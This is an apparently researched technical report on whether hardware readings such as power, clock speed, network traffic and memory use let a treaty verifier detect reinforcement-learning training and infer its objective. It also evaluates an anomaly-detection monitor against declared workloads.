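| Reinforcement learning, generators | About 600 W |
| Reinforcement learning, trainers | 130–220 W |

Scher and Thiergart expected decode to use less power than prefill, but these generators drew nearly as much as chips doing pretraining. A verifier therefore couldn't use average power to identify which chips were generating rollouts.

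The trainers drew little power because they spent about 75 percent of their time waiting for rollouts, even though the layout was asynchronous. Low power draw might help distinguish them from chips doing ordinary fine-tuning. But those chips would also wait if their data arrived slowly, and direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without generating new ones during training, used much less power than other fine-tuning.

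Energy-saving software could make the phases easier to see. Sharma and colleagues built a controller that sets separate clock speeds for generation and training. In one run on shared chips, it settled on 1,830 MHz for generation and 1,425 MHz for training, compared with a default peak of 1,980 MHz. A verifier with trustworthy clock-speed readings could then follow the phases directly. Across eight runs, the controller cut GPU energy per trained token by 4 to 17 percent and slowed none by more than 2 percent, so operators have a reason to adopt something like it. They don't have to, though, and an operator who runs every phase at the same clock speed isn't necessarily hiding anything.

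### How much of the time goes to generation

A simple estimate shows why generation takes so much chip time. It needs about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training, but it uses the arithmetic units much less efficiently. Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second reaches 10 percent of that speed in generation and 40 percent in training. For a 70-billion-parameter model:

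- generating a token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ / 10¹⁴ = 1.4 milliseconds of chip time;
- training on a token takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.05 milliseconds.

If the operator trains on every token, generation takes 1.4 of every 2.45 milliseconds of chip time, or about 57 percent. If it trains on a quarter of them, training takes 0.26 milliseconds per generated token and generation's share rises to about 84 percent. Operators often have good reason to discard rollouts. For example, when all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns almost nothing from them.

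The estimate leaves out scoring, weight transfers and waiting. Measurements from working systems include them and vary widely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed the first 60 steps of a run on Qwen3-32B, an open model, using prompt and answer lengths from real Azure traffic. *RL in the Wild* (2025) compared different kinds of task.

| Source | Workload | Share taken by generation |
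|---|---|---|
| *RL in the Wild* | Some video-understanding tasks | About 30–40% of running time |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Qwen3-32B, ordinary answers | 49% of step time |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning | 58% of step time |
| *Seer* | Three production workloads | 63–87% of step time |
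| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% of computing resources |
| Morrison and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B reasoning model | 71% of GPU-hours |
| *RL in the Wild* | Coding tasks | Over 80% of running time |
| *History Rhymes* | Code and maths, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% and 91% of running time |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% of running time |

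The two estimates fall within this range, but 10 percent utilization looks high for long answers. Generation would take 95 percent of the time in a run that trains on every token only if average utilization during generation were about 0.7 percent. Such a low figure is less surprising if many chips sit idle for most of the phase until the last few answers finish.

A verifier can't identify reinforcement learning by looking for a particular share of generation. The share depends on the task, and *RL in the Wild* found that it could change sharply from one step to the next. It also depends on whether the verifier measures energy or GPU-hours. In the Olmo 3 run, generation took about 88 percent of the energy but a smaller share of the GPU-hours, because the trainers spent so much time idle.

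### Why a generator looks like an inference server

A chip that only generates rollouts performs no backward passes or optimizer updates and holds no optimizer data. Morrison and colleagues call such a generator "functionally identical" to large-scale inference deployment. Its prompts come from a training set and its answers go to a trainer, but this does not change the operations the chip performs.

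The existing classifiers can't settle whether reinforcement learning is taking place. Kimpson's definition, which follows Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains a complete optimizer update. By this definition, a classifier that labels a rollout generator as inference is correct. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Rahman and Tajdari list reinforcement learning among the workloads they recorded, so it is also unclear how well their classifiers would recognise the trainers.

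Reinforcement learning is easier to recognise when generation and training share chips than when they run on separate ones. If generation takes 84 percent of each step, a recording of shared chips at a random moment has at most a 16 percent chance of capturing the training phase. At 16 percent, the chance of missing that phase falls to about 17 percent after 10 such recordings and 3 percent after 20. If the chips are used only for generation, no number of recordings would show a weight update.

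Even after finding both phases, the verifier would have to rule out ordinary training with breaks for evaluation. The share of time spent in each phase should help, because evaluation normally takes up a small part of an ordinary training run, while generation often takes up most of a reinforcement-learning run.

Constant load throughout the day is weak evidence that a generator is dedicated to a training run. A training run can keep its generators busy all night, while human demand on a public service rises and falls, but offline jobs such as translating a large archive can also produce constant load.

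The power rhythm may even be misleading. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) analysed five measured traces and found that both online and offline inference had a cycle of about 0.75 seconds, or about 1.3 Hz, which is within the range that the tracker built by Kimpson and colleagues searches for training. The training traces repeated every 10 to 13 seconds, which is too slow for the tracker. On those systems, the tracker might therefore flag the generators and miss the trainers, though five traces are too few to show how common this is.

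### Weight deliveries as a fingerprint

For a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, each delivery contains about 140 GB, and every copy of the model among the generators needs one. At 100 GB per second, roughly the speed that Baker and colleagues give for links between servers, a delivery takes 1.4 seconds. If a step takes 15 minutes, each copy receives 96 deliveries a day, or about 13 TB.

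Much less data travels in the other direction. One of Sharma and colleagues' larger workloads generates 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. At 10,000 tokens per answer, close to the average for the Olmo 3 reasoning models, each step produces about 20 million tokens. At 17 bits per token, that is about 44 MB, 3,200 times less than one delivery of weights. Sending each token's probability as well would roughly triple the return traffic, which would still be roughly 1,000 times less than the weights.

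Weight deliveries go one way, have a nearly constant size and follow an optimizer update. Together, these features distinguish them from gradients and key-value caches, even if the operator encrypts the traffic.

The pattern of weight transfers is clearest when separate training and generation pools take turns, because all the generators need new weights at the same point in the step. In *Laminar* (2025), an asynchronous system, the trainer sends its weights once to a relay, and each generator collects them from a relay when it is ready. The generators don't have to pause together, so a verifier would see deliveries scattered over time. It would have to measure traffic close to the generators to count every delivery.

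Some reinforcement learning runs send only small weight updates, or none that a network tap could see. An operator using LoRA needs to send only the added matrices, which take up about 0.7 GB if they hold 0.5 percent as many parameters as the model. When all phases share the same chips, the weights can stay within that group of chips, and a tap outside it may record nothing.

No one appears to have tested this fingerprint on real network recordings. The papers on reinforcement-learning systems measure how long deliveries delay the work but not whether an outsider could recognize them.

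### Activities that resemble reinforcement learning

Several other activities involve generating large amounts of text or repeatedly loading new weights. They differ from reinforcement learning in how the generators and trainers are connected:

| Activity | Do new weights reach the generators? | Does the generated text reach the trainers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | At every step or every few steps | Throughout the run |
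| Generating synthetic data, then fine-tuning | Only if the operator starts another round | Once per round |
| Serving a frequently refreshed model | With each new release | Only if the operator trains on the conversations |
| Evaluating a model during training | With each checkpoint tested | Normally not |
| Serving agents that use tools | With each new release | Only if the operator trains on their actions |

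**Synthetic data.** An operator may use one model to write training examples and later fine-tune a model on them. The Olmo 3 developers generated data on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips, and trained on a separate cluster of NVIDIA chips in Texas. Generation took about 4.9 million GPU-hours, counting each AMD chip as two GPUs. An observer at Frontier would have seen inference, while an observer in Texas would have seen training but not where the data came from.

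If the generating model never receives updated weights, the work isn't reinforcement learning in the sense used here. But an operator might generate answers, fine-tune on the best ones, and use the new model to generate the next set. One round of this is ordinary training on synthetic data, while hundreds of rounds are reinforcement learning by most definitions, and the hardware gives no natural dividing point between them.

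**A frequently refreshed service.** A company that updates its public model once a day sends 140 GB to each copy daily, compared with 96 such deliveries a day in the example above. This difference in frequency helps distinguish the service from reinforcement learning, but a service also loads weights whenever it adds servers to meet demand. Those transfers have the right size and direction even though no training is taking place. A verifier could tell that the weights hadn't changed by comparing their hashes, but not by recording volume alone. A service that does change its weights every hour, using feedback from its users, may be doing reinforcement learning, with customers supplying the prompts and perhaps the rewards.

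A large evaluation, which generates and scores answers to thousands of test questions, closely resembles the first two phases of a reinforcement-learning step. Power may fall in the same way while the last long answers finish.

Testing a model throughout its pretraining is even harder to distinguish from reinforcement learning. The training chips send each new checkpoint to the evaluation chips, which generate and score answers before the next one arrives, so the weight transfers are as large as in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also sends the generated text back to the training chips, but this text amounts to only tens of megabytes per step, and a verifier could easily miss it among logs and other routine traffic.

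**Agents that wait on tools.** An agent may pause while a program runs or a web page loads. Its chips then handle other requests or sit idle, whether the agent is working for a customer or producing a rollout. Long tasks can also make weight deliveries less frequent. A synchronous run that waits six hours for its agents to finish delivers weights only four times a day, about as often as a busy company might refresh its service. Morrison and colleagues expect agents and tool use to lengthen rollouts, possibly by orders of magnitude, so weight deliveries may become a less useful sign of reinforcement learning.

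### Evidence that connects the two pools

The strongest physical evidence would be that the generators and trainers depend on each other. In a synchronous run, one very long answer delays the end of generation, which delays the next update and then the next delivery of weights. A verifier with accurately timed records from both pools could check whether the trainers repeatedly start late when the generators finish late. Pretraining with regular evaluations shouldn't show this dependence, because the trainers can continue without the results.

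Asynchronous runs allow more slack between the generators and trainers, but usually limit it. Sharma and colleagues capped the *policy age*, which is how many versions the model in training is ahead of the one that wrote a rollout, at one or two. If the generators slow down for long enough, the trainers have to wait. A verifier could look for this delay over hours, though it would be harder to establish than one that recurs at every step. A scoring program that serves both pools, or a shared network fault, could also slow them down together.

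This kind of evidence takes many steps to accumulate, but much reinforcement learning consists of shorter experiments. In the Olmo 3 project, the final runs used about 8 percent of the GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning, and the rest went into development, such as testing reward designs and settings. A verifier would therefore have to connect generators and trainers across many trial runs as well as one long production run.

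Recognising reinforcement learning requires records from every relevant chip. Measurements from only the chips that train the model might show intermittent training, while measurements from only the chips that generate its outputs show inference. Even fully linking the two sets of measurements wouldn't reveal what the rewards encouraged.

### When rules permit inference but restrict training

Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an agreement that would restrict or prohibit training above certain compute thresholds while allowing inference. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify under such an agreement because much of the computation used to produce the trained model is inference. In the estimate above, generation accounts for 25 percent of all operations if the operator trains on every token and 57 percent if it trains on a quarter of them. A threshold that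 counted only the trainers' forward passes, backward passes and updates would exclude all of this generation.

Reinforcement learning also generally needs less communication between chips than pretraining, which weakens rules that permit inference but restrict training, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out.

An agreement could define rollouts as part of training and count them toward the limit. The verifier would then have to identify which inference produced them. For the final run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, this would have meant linking 68,500 GPU-hours of apparently ordinary inference to 27,400 GPU-hours on the trainers.

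## Whether hardware readings reveal the training objective

A verifier that has matched generators to trainers and recognized reinforcement learning still doesn't know whether the rewards favour correct proofs or working malware. Some parts of an objective are easier to observe than others, so it helps to divide it into three layers:

- The *structure* is the set of models that the formula involves and the passes they have to make.
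- The *coefficients* are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the formula counts.
- The *content* is the text the model imitates, or the behaviour that the labels and rewards favour.

A rule about what a model may learn to do would mostly concern content. Hardware readings can give good evidence about structure, but almost none about coefficients and only ambiguous evidence about content.

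### Four objectives and the models they need

In the formulas below, *p* is the probability that the model in training assigns to a token or an answer, given the text before it. Next-token training, the usual method in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, minimizes the average of

*loss = −log p(next token)*

and needs only the model itself.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It compares the model with a frozen *reference model*, normally a copy of the model from before this stage of training. If *p₀* is the reference model's probability, the loss for one pair is

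*loss = −log σ(β × {log[p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]})*

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the reference. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the reference does.

PPO learns from rollouts. For each token, it maximizes

*min(r × A, clip(r) × A)*

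where *r* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout, and *A* is the advantage. Clipping keeps *r* within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that the model gains nothing by changing too much in one update. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, PPO estimates the advantage from the rewards and a learned value function, which is the critic's job.

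*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical PPO system as having four models: the model being trained (the actor), a critic, a reference model and a reward model. After the actor generates its answers, the other three each make one forward pass over them. The system then trains the actor and the critic.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives its advantage as

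*A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation*

where the group is the set of answers to one prompt. The version in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also subtracts a penalty, again weighted by a coefficient β, for moving away from the reference model. PPO usually takes a similar penalty out of the reward instead, which changes the formula but requires no other model.

The table assumes that all the models are the same size and that the operator uses Adam and trains on each token once. It leaves out the key-value cache and any separate copies of the model for generation.

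| Method | Models in memory | Operations per parameter per token | Bytes per parameter | Memory at 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | Trained model | 6 | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| DPO | Trained model, reference | 6 + 2 = 8 | 18 | 1,260 GB |
| GRPO, rewards from a program | Trained model, reference | 2 (generation) + 2 + 6 = 10 | 18 | 1,260 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Trained model, reference, reward model | 2 (generation) + 4 + 6 = 12 | 20 | 1,400 GB |
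| PPO with a reward model | Trained model, critic, reference, reward model | 2 (generation) + 6 + 12 = 20 | 36 | 2,520 GB |

PPO needs more memory than GRPO because it also trains a critic. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the critic is usually similar in size to the trained model, and it needs its own gradients and optimizer data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three sets of weights for PPO (trained model, reference and critic) and two for GRPO. A verifier who knew the size of the trained model could probably distinguish the two methods by memory use alone.

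The critic might also be visible in how the work is divided among chips. Some of the software that Sheng and colleagues compare puts the trained model and the critic on separate chips. A verifier would then see two pools of chips performing backward passes in the same phase, and only one of them would send its weights to the generators.

### How far the structure can be inferred

These differences are much less useful when the verifier doesn't know the size of the models. Sheng and colleagues mention that developers may pair a trained model of 7 billion parameters with a critic and a reward model of 70 billion each. With a 7-billion-parameter reference model, that system needs 1,386 GB, the same as DPO on a model with 77 billion parameters. The verifier would have to look for text generation to tell them apart.

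The choice of optimizer can also mask the reference model's memory use. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO with RMSprop by default, which stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. This saves 4 bytes per parameter, so DPO with RMSprop uses about 14 bytes per parameter, less than next-token training with Adam.

In DPO, the reference model may not be present during training. The model never changes and the answers are fixed in advance, so an operator can compute its probabilities for them once, store two numbers per pair of answers, and delete the model. Training then uses the same forward and backward passes as ordinary fine-tuning. The Olmo 3 measurements showed much lower power draw in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning, but average power alone doesn't establish that DPO's training objective caused the difference.

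The structure of a training run occasionally hints at its purpose. Sheng and colleagues describe Safe-RLHF, a variant of PPO that adds a *cost model* fitted to safety labels. If a verifier found an extra model making one forward pass over every answer, safety training would be one possible explanation, but a second reward model that scored writing style would make the same pass.

### Coefficients

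Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 in most of their experiments and to 0.5 for summarization. Changing β or the learning rate replaces one number in a multiplication that the chip performs anyway.

Small changes to the arithmetic can decide whether training works. The DPO gradient gives more weight to a pair of answers when the model currently ranks them wrongly. For comparison, Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weight. On summarization, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. If the operator computes the reference probabilities beforehand, the two methods differ by only a handful of the trillions of operations the chip performs on each pair.

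Setting a coefficient to zero can change hardware readings if it makes a model unnecessary. With β at zero, GRPO has no penalty to compute, so the operator can drop the reference model and its forward pass. The verifier might notice that the pass is missing, but it would not learn the size of a nonzero β this way.

### Reversing what the model learns

The case against reading the content from hardware measurements can be set out as an argument:

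1. Reversing an objective changes only the values that the program processes.
2. The operations a chip performs, and the data it moves, depend on the program and the sizes of its arrays, but not on the values in them.
3. The verifier's readings depend only on those operations and data movements.
4. So an objective and its opposite produce the same readings.

DPO gives the clearest support for the first premise. In Rafailov and colleagues' published code for the loss, two lists of batch positions identify the preferred and rejected answers. If someone swaps the lists, the program runs the same passes over the same answers, but the model learns to prefer the answers people rejected.

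At the first step, even the values in the two runs are almost identical. The model still equals its reference, so the expression inside σ is zero and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair in both runs. The forward passes process the same numbers. The gradients have the same sizes but opposite signs, so in ordinary floating-point formats they differ only in the sign bit. The runs differ more widely only after the first update moves the weights in opposite directions.

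The same thing happens in GRPO. In the earlier example, one of four answers to a maths problem was correct. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives the correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If the program rewards wrong answers instead, the advantages become −1.73 and 0.58, but the arrays stay the same size.

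The rewards that express the training objective take up very little data. In a step with 128 prompts and 16 answers to each, rewards of 0 or 1 take up 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes. Sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model once takes more than 500 million times as much data.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that when the objective is reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best possible model unchanged. Even someone with full access to that model couldn't recover the exact reward function, but they wouldn't need to, since reward functions that differ only in this way produce the same behaviour. Reversing the preferences, however, produces a model with the opposite behaviour.

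The second premise holds well for dense models and fixed data, but it has exceptions. In a mixture-of-experts model, the values determine which experts process a token. In reinforcement learning, the values determine when the model stops writing. The third premise is false as stated, because the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers it processes.

### How much the values affect power

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. If successive numbers have similar bits, fewer circuits switch. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this effect on an A100 by multiplying matrices of the same size filled with six kinds of data. With the number format and memory use held fixed, the kind of data that used the most energy took 1.88 times as much per operation as the kind that used the least. A separate test in a 16-bit format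 gave a factor of 1.83.

The values also affected clock speed. In the separate test, the card automatically ran at 1,410 MHz for the data that drew the least power and 1,335 MHz for the data that drew the most. So a verifier can see differences between values in ordinary telemetry as well as on a power meter.

Matrices of all zeros took the least energy. Matrices with only four distinct values took more, and matrices with half their columns set to zero took more still. The other three kinds of data took about the same energy as each other: random numbers spread evenly over a range, random numbers from a bell curve, and a pattern designed to switch as many bits as possible.

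The researchers used the bell-curve numbers to stand in for the data in a real model. Two training runs with different objectives would normally both use dense data of this sort, so the difference between them should be far smaller than a factor of 1.88, though the measurements don't establish how small.

Other influences on energy use could also hide a small difference. The number format alone changed energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Even among cards of the same model, the highest and lowest energy use differed by 2 to 3 percent. A verifier could avoid that variation by comparing runs on one card and averaging over a long time. A Rogowski coil wouldn't help, since it doesn't measure average power.

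Rewards might visibly affect power in one case, when all the answers to a prompt get the same reward and GRPO therefore gives each an advantage of zero. If the operator keeps these answers in the batch and uses no reference penalty, their gradients are also zero, and the chip spends part of the backward pass multiplying by zeros. Lower power in that phase could therefore indicate how often the answers to a prompt all succeed or all fail. However, reversing the reward wouldn't change this effect, because equal rewards would still be equal.

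Different computations can produce the same power reading. In one experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, two runs on the same card used the same energy to within 0.9 percent, although one did substantially more work. A verifier who measures an unusual energy level has to choose among every combination of values, format, clock speed and workload that could have caused it.

### Changes in the rollouts

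Reinforcement learning should provide stronger evidence of the objective than the energy of individual operations does, because the model's behaviour affects how much computation training takes. In the earlier example, a model learns either to refuse requests for malware or to comply with them. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer can choose examples of equal length, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and a refusal may take two sentences while a program takes several pages. If the rewards favour refusal, generation should become shorter as training proceeds, and if they favour compliance, it should stay long or grow.

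A verifier could measure this change, because generation takes less time, the key-value caches shrink and less text travels to the trainers. The two objectives produced the same readings at the first step but might be easy to distinguish by the hundredth.

That would work only if the verifier already knew that the run had one of these two objectives. Answers also get shorter when rewards favour concise writing, when the prompts become easier or when the operator lowers the limit on length. A given objective doesn't always have the same effect, either. Rewarding correct answers lengthens the rollouts if longer reasoning helps, and shortens them if the model's wrong answers tend to be long-winded.

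Suppose answers become shorter in 90 percent of training runs that reward refusal and in 60 percent of other runs. Seeing shorter answers then multiplies the odds that a run rewards refusal by 90/60, or 1.5. A verifier who had put the chance at 50 percent should raise it to 60 percent. If only one run in 20 rewards refusal, the chance rises from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

The verifier also has no obvious way to find the two percentages. It would need recordings of many runs that have known objectives and use models, prompts and settings similar to those of the unknown run, but the operator keeps the model and prompts secret. If the operator disclosed them along with the objective, the verifier could check that declaration instead of inferring the objective from scratch.

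The single-chip classifiers don't address this problem, because none of their labels distinguishes one objective from another. A direct test could fine-tune one model 100 times with DPO on the same pairs, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the runs. A classifier would then use the current traces to label each run as swapped or not. Random guessing would label 60 or more runs correctly only about 3 percent of the time.

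A good score would show that values leave a usable trace when the model, the data and both possible objectives are known. To be useful to a verifier, the classifier would also have to work on models and objectives absent from its training data. The same test with GRPO would probably be easier to pass, because rollout lengths could change, but passing it would be weaker evidence that the values themselves leave a trace.

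### A judge that reads the reasoning

Some objectives require enough extra computation to be partly visible in hardware measurements. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a rule might forbid operators from rewarding or penalizing that text. If an operator used a second model, a *judge*, to read and score the reasoning, a verifier might be able to detect it.

If each step produces 2,048 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the judge has about 20 million tokens to read. For a judge with 70 billion parameters:

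- reading everything takes 2 × 70 billion × 20 million = 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations;
- reading only a final answer of 500 tokens from each rollout takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

On 64 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the judge would take about 110 seconds to read every token and 5.5 seconds to read only the answers. A verifier that knew the judge's size could probably see the difference in a 15-minute step. Without knowing the size, it could not use the number of operations to distinguish this judge reading only the answers from a 3.5-billion-parameter judge reading every token, because both would perform the same number. Memory use could help distinguish them, since the smaller judge's weights take up 7 GB and the larger one's 140 GB.

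The reference model is a more serious source of confusion. It also makes a forward pass over every token of every rollout, including the reasoning, so a reference model with 70 billion parameters does nearly the same work as the judge. Sheng and colleagues note that a reward model's last layer outputs a single score, while a language model's last layer covers its whole vocabulary. In a model like Llama 3 70B, the vocabulary layer holds about 1.5 percent of the parameters. Omitting it would shorten a pass by roughly that much, which would be hard to detect among ordinary variations in timing. A judge that writes out its verdict keeps the full layer but adds a decode phase, which the verifier might find easier to spot.

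Even if the verifier identified a judge with certainty, the judge might have a permitted purpose. An operator could use one to check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and save the results for its staff, without letting them affect the reward. The forward passes would be the same as in the forbidden case, and the difference would be whether a few kilobytes of scores reached the program that computes the advantages.

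Ruling out a large judge model may be easier than proving that an operator misused one. If the verifier could account for all the memory and forward passes, none would be left for a judge model. But an operator could still penalize certain words in the reasoning with a simple program on a CPU, which GPU measurements would not detect.

### What side channels have recovered

Researchers have extracted far more from physical emissions than the type of workload, mostly in studies of possible attacks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that recovered neural networks' architectures and weights, as well as text that users had entered.

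In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?*, Maia and colleagues (2022) used the magnetic emissions of a GPU to infer a network's architecture. Kimpson and colleagues describe similar results from traffic between chip and memory, and from power counters and timing that another program on the same machine could read. A verifier who knew the architecture accurately could interpret memory use and operation counts much better, which would resolve many of the doubts about structure. The verifier would still learn nothing about whether the rewards favoured refusal or compliance.

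**Weights.** Horváth and colleagues (2026) studied electromagnetic attacks both close to the device and at a distance in *Kraken*. If a verifier could recover complete weights from before and after training, it could run both versions of the model and compare their answers. This would be strong evidence about the content of the objective, but still indirect, because a model can pick up a behaviour that nobody deliberately rewarded.

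In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) reconstructed text from the experts that a mixture-of-experts model selects for each token. The method works only on this type of model, and only if an observer can obtain the selections. A meter that records only a building's total power wouldn't provide them.

How much the text would reveal depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the text includes the answers the model learns to imitate, so it reveals most of the content. In DPO, the verifier would have both answers in every pair but wouldn't know which was preferred. In reinforcement learning, the verifier couldn't tell the rewards from the rollouts of a single step, but should be able to infer them from the rollouts of a whole run, because the answers gradually shift toward what the operator rewards.

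The results show that physical measurements could in principle reveal the content of an objective. They also suggest that a sensor able to do this would also collect the weights or the text. But an attack on one device doesn't show that the same is possible in a data centre, where thousands of chips run at once and the operator has good reason to shield them.

### The conflict with confidentiality

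Hardware readings that reveal the training objective are a problem because monitoring was supposed to work without the verifier seeing the model or the data. O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to resist monitoring that could expose trade secrets, and governments to be even more protective of military systems. They also worry that a leak could pass one developer's breakthrough to its rivals, and that even the fear of leaks could push developers to move faster to stay ahead.

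An operator that accepts a power sensor might therefore insist on limiting what it can record. This may barely affect the detection of training, since the current probe worked almost as well at a much lower sampling rate. A slower sensor should also expose less about the weights, though the operator would want evidence of that before agreeing. The same limit would make the objective harder to infer, since any trace of the content is likely to be in the details the operator wants removed.

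O'Gara and colleagues distinguish classifying a workload from checking properties of the model or its training data. They think a verifier could classify a workload from patterns in hardware measurements. To check properties of the model or data, they suggest *secure enclaves*, protected areas of a chip that could examine the data privately and release only a signed answer, such as whether a dataset contained material on building weapons.

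An enclave would avoid part of the conflict, because the verifier would receive the answer without the data behind it. But the verifier would then have to trust hardware the operator holds, and the external sensor was meant to make that trust unnecessary. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the designers of existing enclaves planned for different attackers, so researchers would have to test the enclaves again for this use.

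They also leave open how to check a dataset when a run is spread over many chips and only some of them handle the input. Even fewer may handle the labels and rewards. With pipeline parallelism, the chips that hold the last layers normally compute the loss, and the others receive only intermediate results and gradients. A check on the objective would have to cover the chips that compute the loss and any other processors that assign the rewards.

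## Checking a declared workload instead of identifying an unknown one

Inferring an objective is hard mainly because the chips could be running many workloads. If an agreement requires the operator to declare every workload, the verifier only has to check whether the measurements match the declaration, and any mismatch needs an explanation.

According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to establish that the declared work ran and that the same chips did little else. Re-execution can help with the first part, and measurements of current and power can help with the second.

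### A signature check on one chip

Kimpson tested a signature check on one H200 running a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The declared work was prefill, decode and idle periods. He fitted his detector only to recordings of this work, with no examples of training.

The detector, an *isolation forest*, measures how unusual a recording is. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual recording has few close neighbours, so it takes fewer splits to separate it from the rest. The fewer splits a new recording needs on average, the higher its score. Kimpson computed 25 features for each five-second window of current and set the alarm threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in a separate set of declared recordings.

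The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a day of data that Kimpson held out for testing, it flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle ones.

Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor. Once a second, it scored the latest five seconds, and it raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores were too high. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, but Kimpson counted 47 episodes as detected because an alarm was already on when they began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

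These results are impressive for a detector built without any examples of training, but the test was fairly easy. Kimpson didn't adapt the disguises to the detector, and he left out the one that had most reduced detection in earlier studies. All 188 episodes used the same type of disguise.

The two ranges of scores also overlapped slightly, with declared work scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. They could overlap more for an operator serving many models to many users, whose declared work would be much more varied.

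The recordings also help show how often a classifier mistakes language-model serving for training, which the classifier studies left open. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data. Neither labelled any of his decode windows as training. The version fitted without disguised training mislabelled 2.4 percent of prefill windows, but the version hardened against disguises mislabelled all of them.

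### Faulty reference recordings

The signature check depends on its *reference*, the recordings of permitted work. One part of the reference is used to train the detector to recognize declared work, and the other to set the alarm threshold.

If a declared workload is missing from both parts, the monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong. When Kimpson used only decode recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

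The check can also fail silently. Kimpson fitted the detector to decode alone but used both decode and idle recordings to set the threshold. Because the detector had not been fitted to idle recordings, it gave them high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above nearly all the scores that training produced. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on the declared decode and idle recordings. An honest inspector could cause this failure by forgetting to include one recording when fitting the detector.

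The monitor can also miss training if the reference recordings contain some, and a small amount may be enough. The verifier therefore has to make sure that the operator can't train while inspectors record the reference. It also needs recordings from several days to limit false alarms. In a rougher test, a monitor whose reference came from a few minutes of one decode run flagged 29 percent of decode from other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run.

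A monitor that raises no flags may be working, or it may be unable to detect training, so the verifier has to test it on known cases of training. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all the ordinary training he tested it on, while the silently failing one flagged 0.17 percent.

However, ordinary training is an easy test. When the recordings used to set the threshold included some training, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 percent of ordinary training but missed one disguised run entirely. The known cases must be as hard to detect as the training the verifier is worried about. So the verifier can fit the detector without examples of disguised training, but needs them to test it.

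### Alarms on one chip and on 10,000

An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. Ordinary programs unrelated to AI kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. It also flagged every window of a run that carried out training steps but discarded all the updates, so an alarm doesn't show that the operator trained a model. A higher score doesn't make training more likely either. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent cause.

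The number of false alarms determines how many investigations the verifier has to carry out. Kimpson doesn't claim that his rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours would apply to other chips, but if it did, a site with 10,000 chips would produce:

- 10,000 / 8.8 = about 1,100 false alarms an hour;
- about 27,000 false alarms a day.

The true rate could be far higher or lower. The single alarm came while the chip was idle, and the test day included less than half an hour of declared decode. There were no alarms during decode, but so short a test is consistent with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour per chip, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips.

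Suppose the verifier could accept one false alarm per chip per year, which would still mean 27 a day at this site. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher, it would need about 26,000 chip-hours of declared work without an alarm. That would take three years on one chip but less than three hours on 10,000, so a pilot at a real data centre could quickly test whether the rate is low enough.

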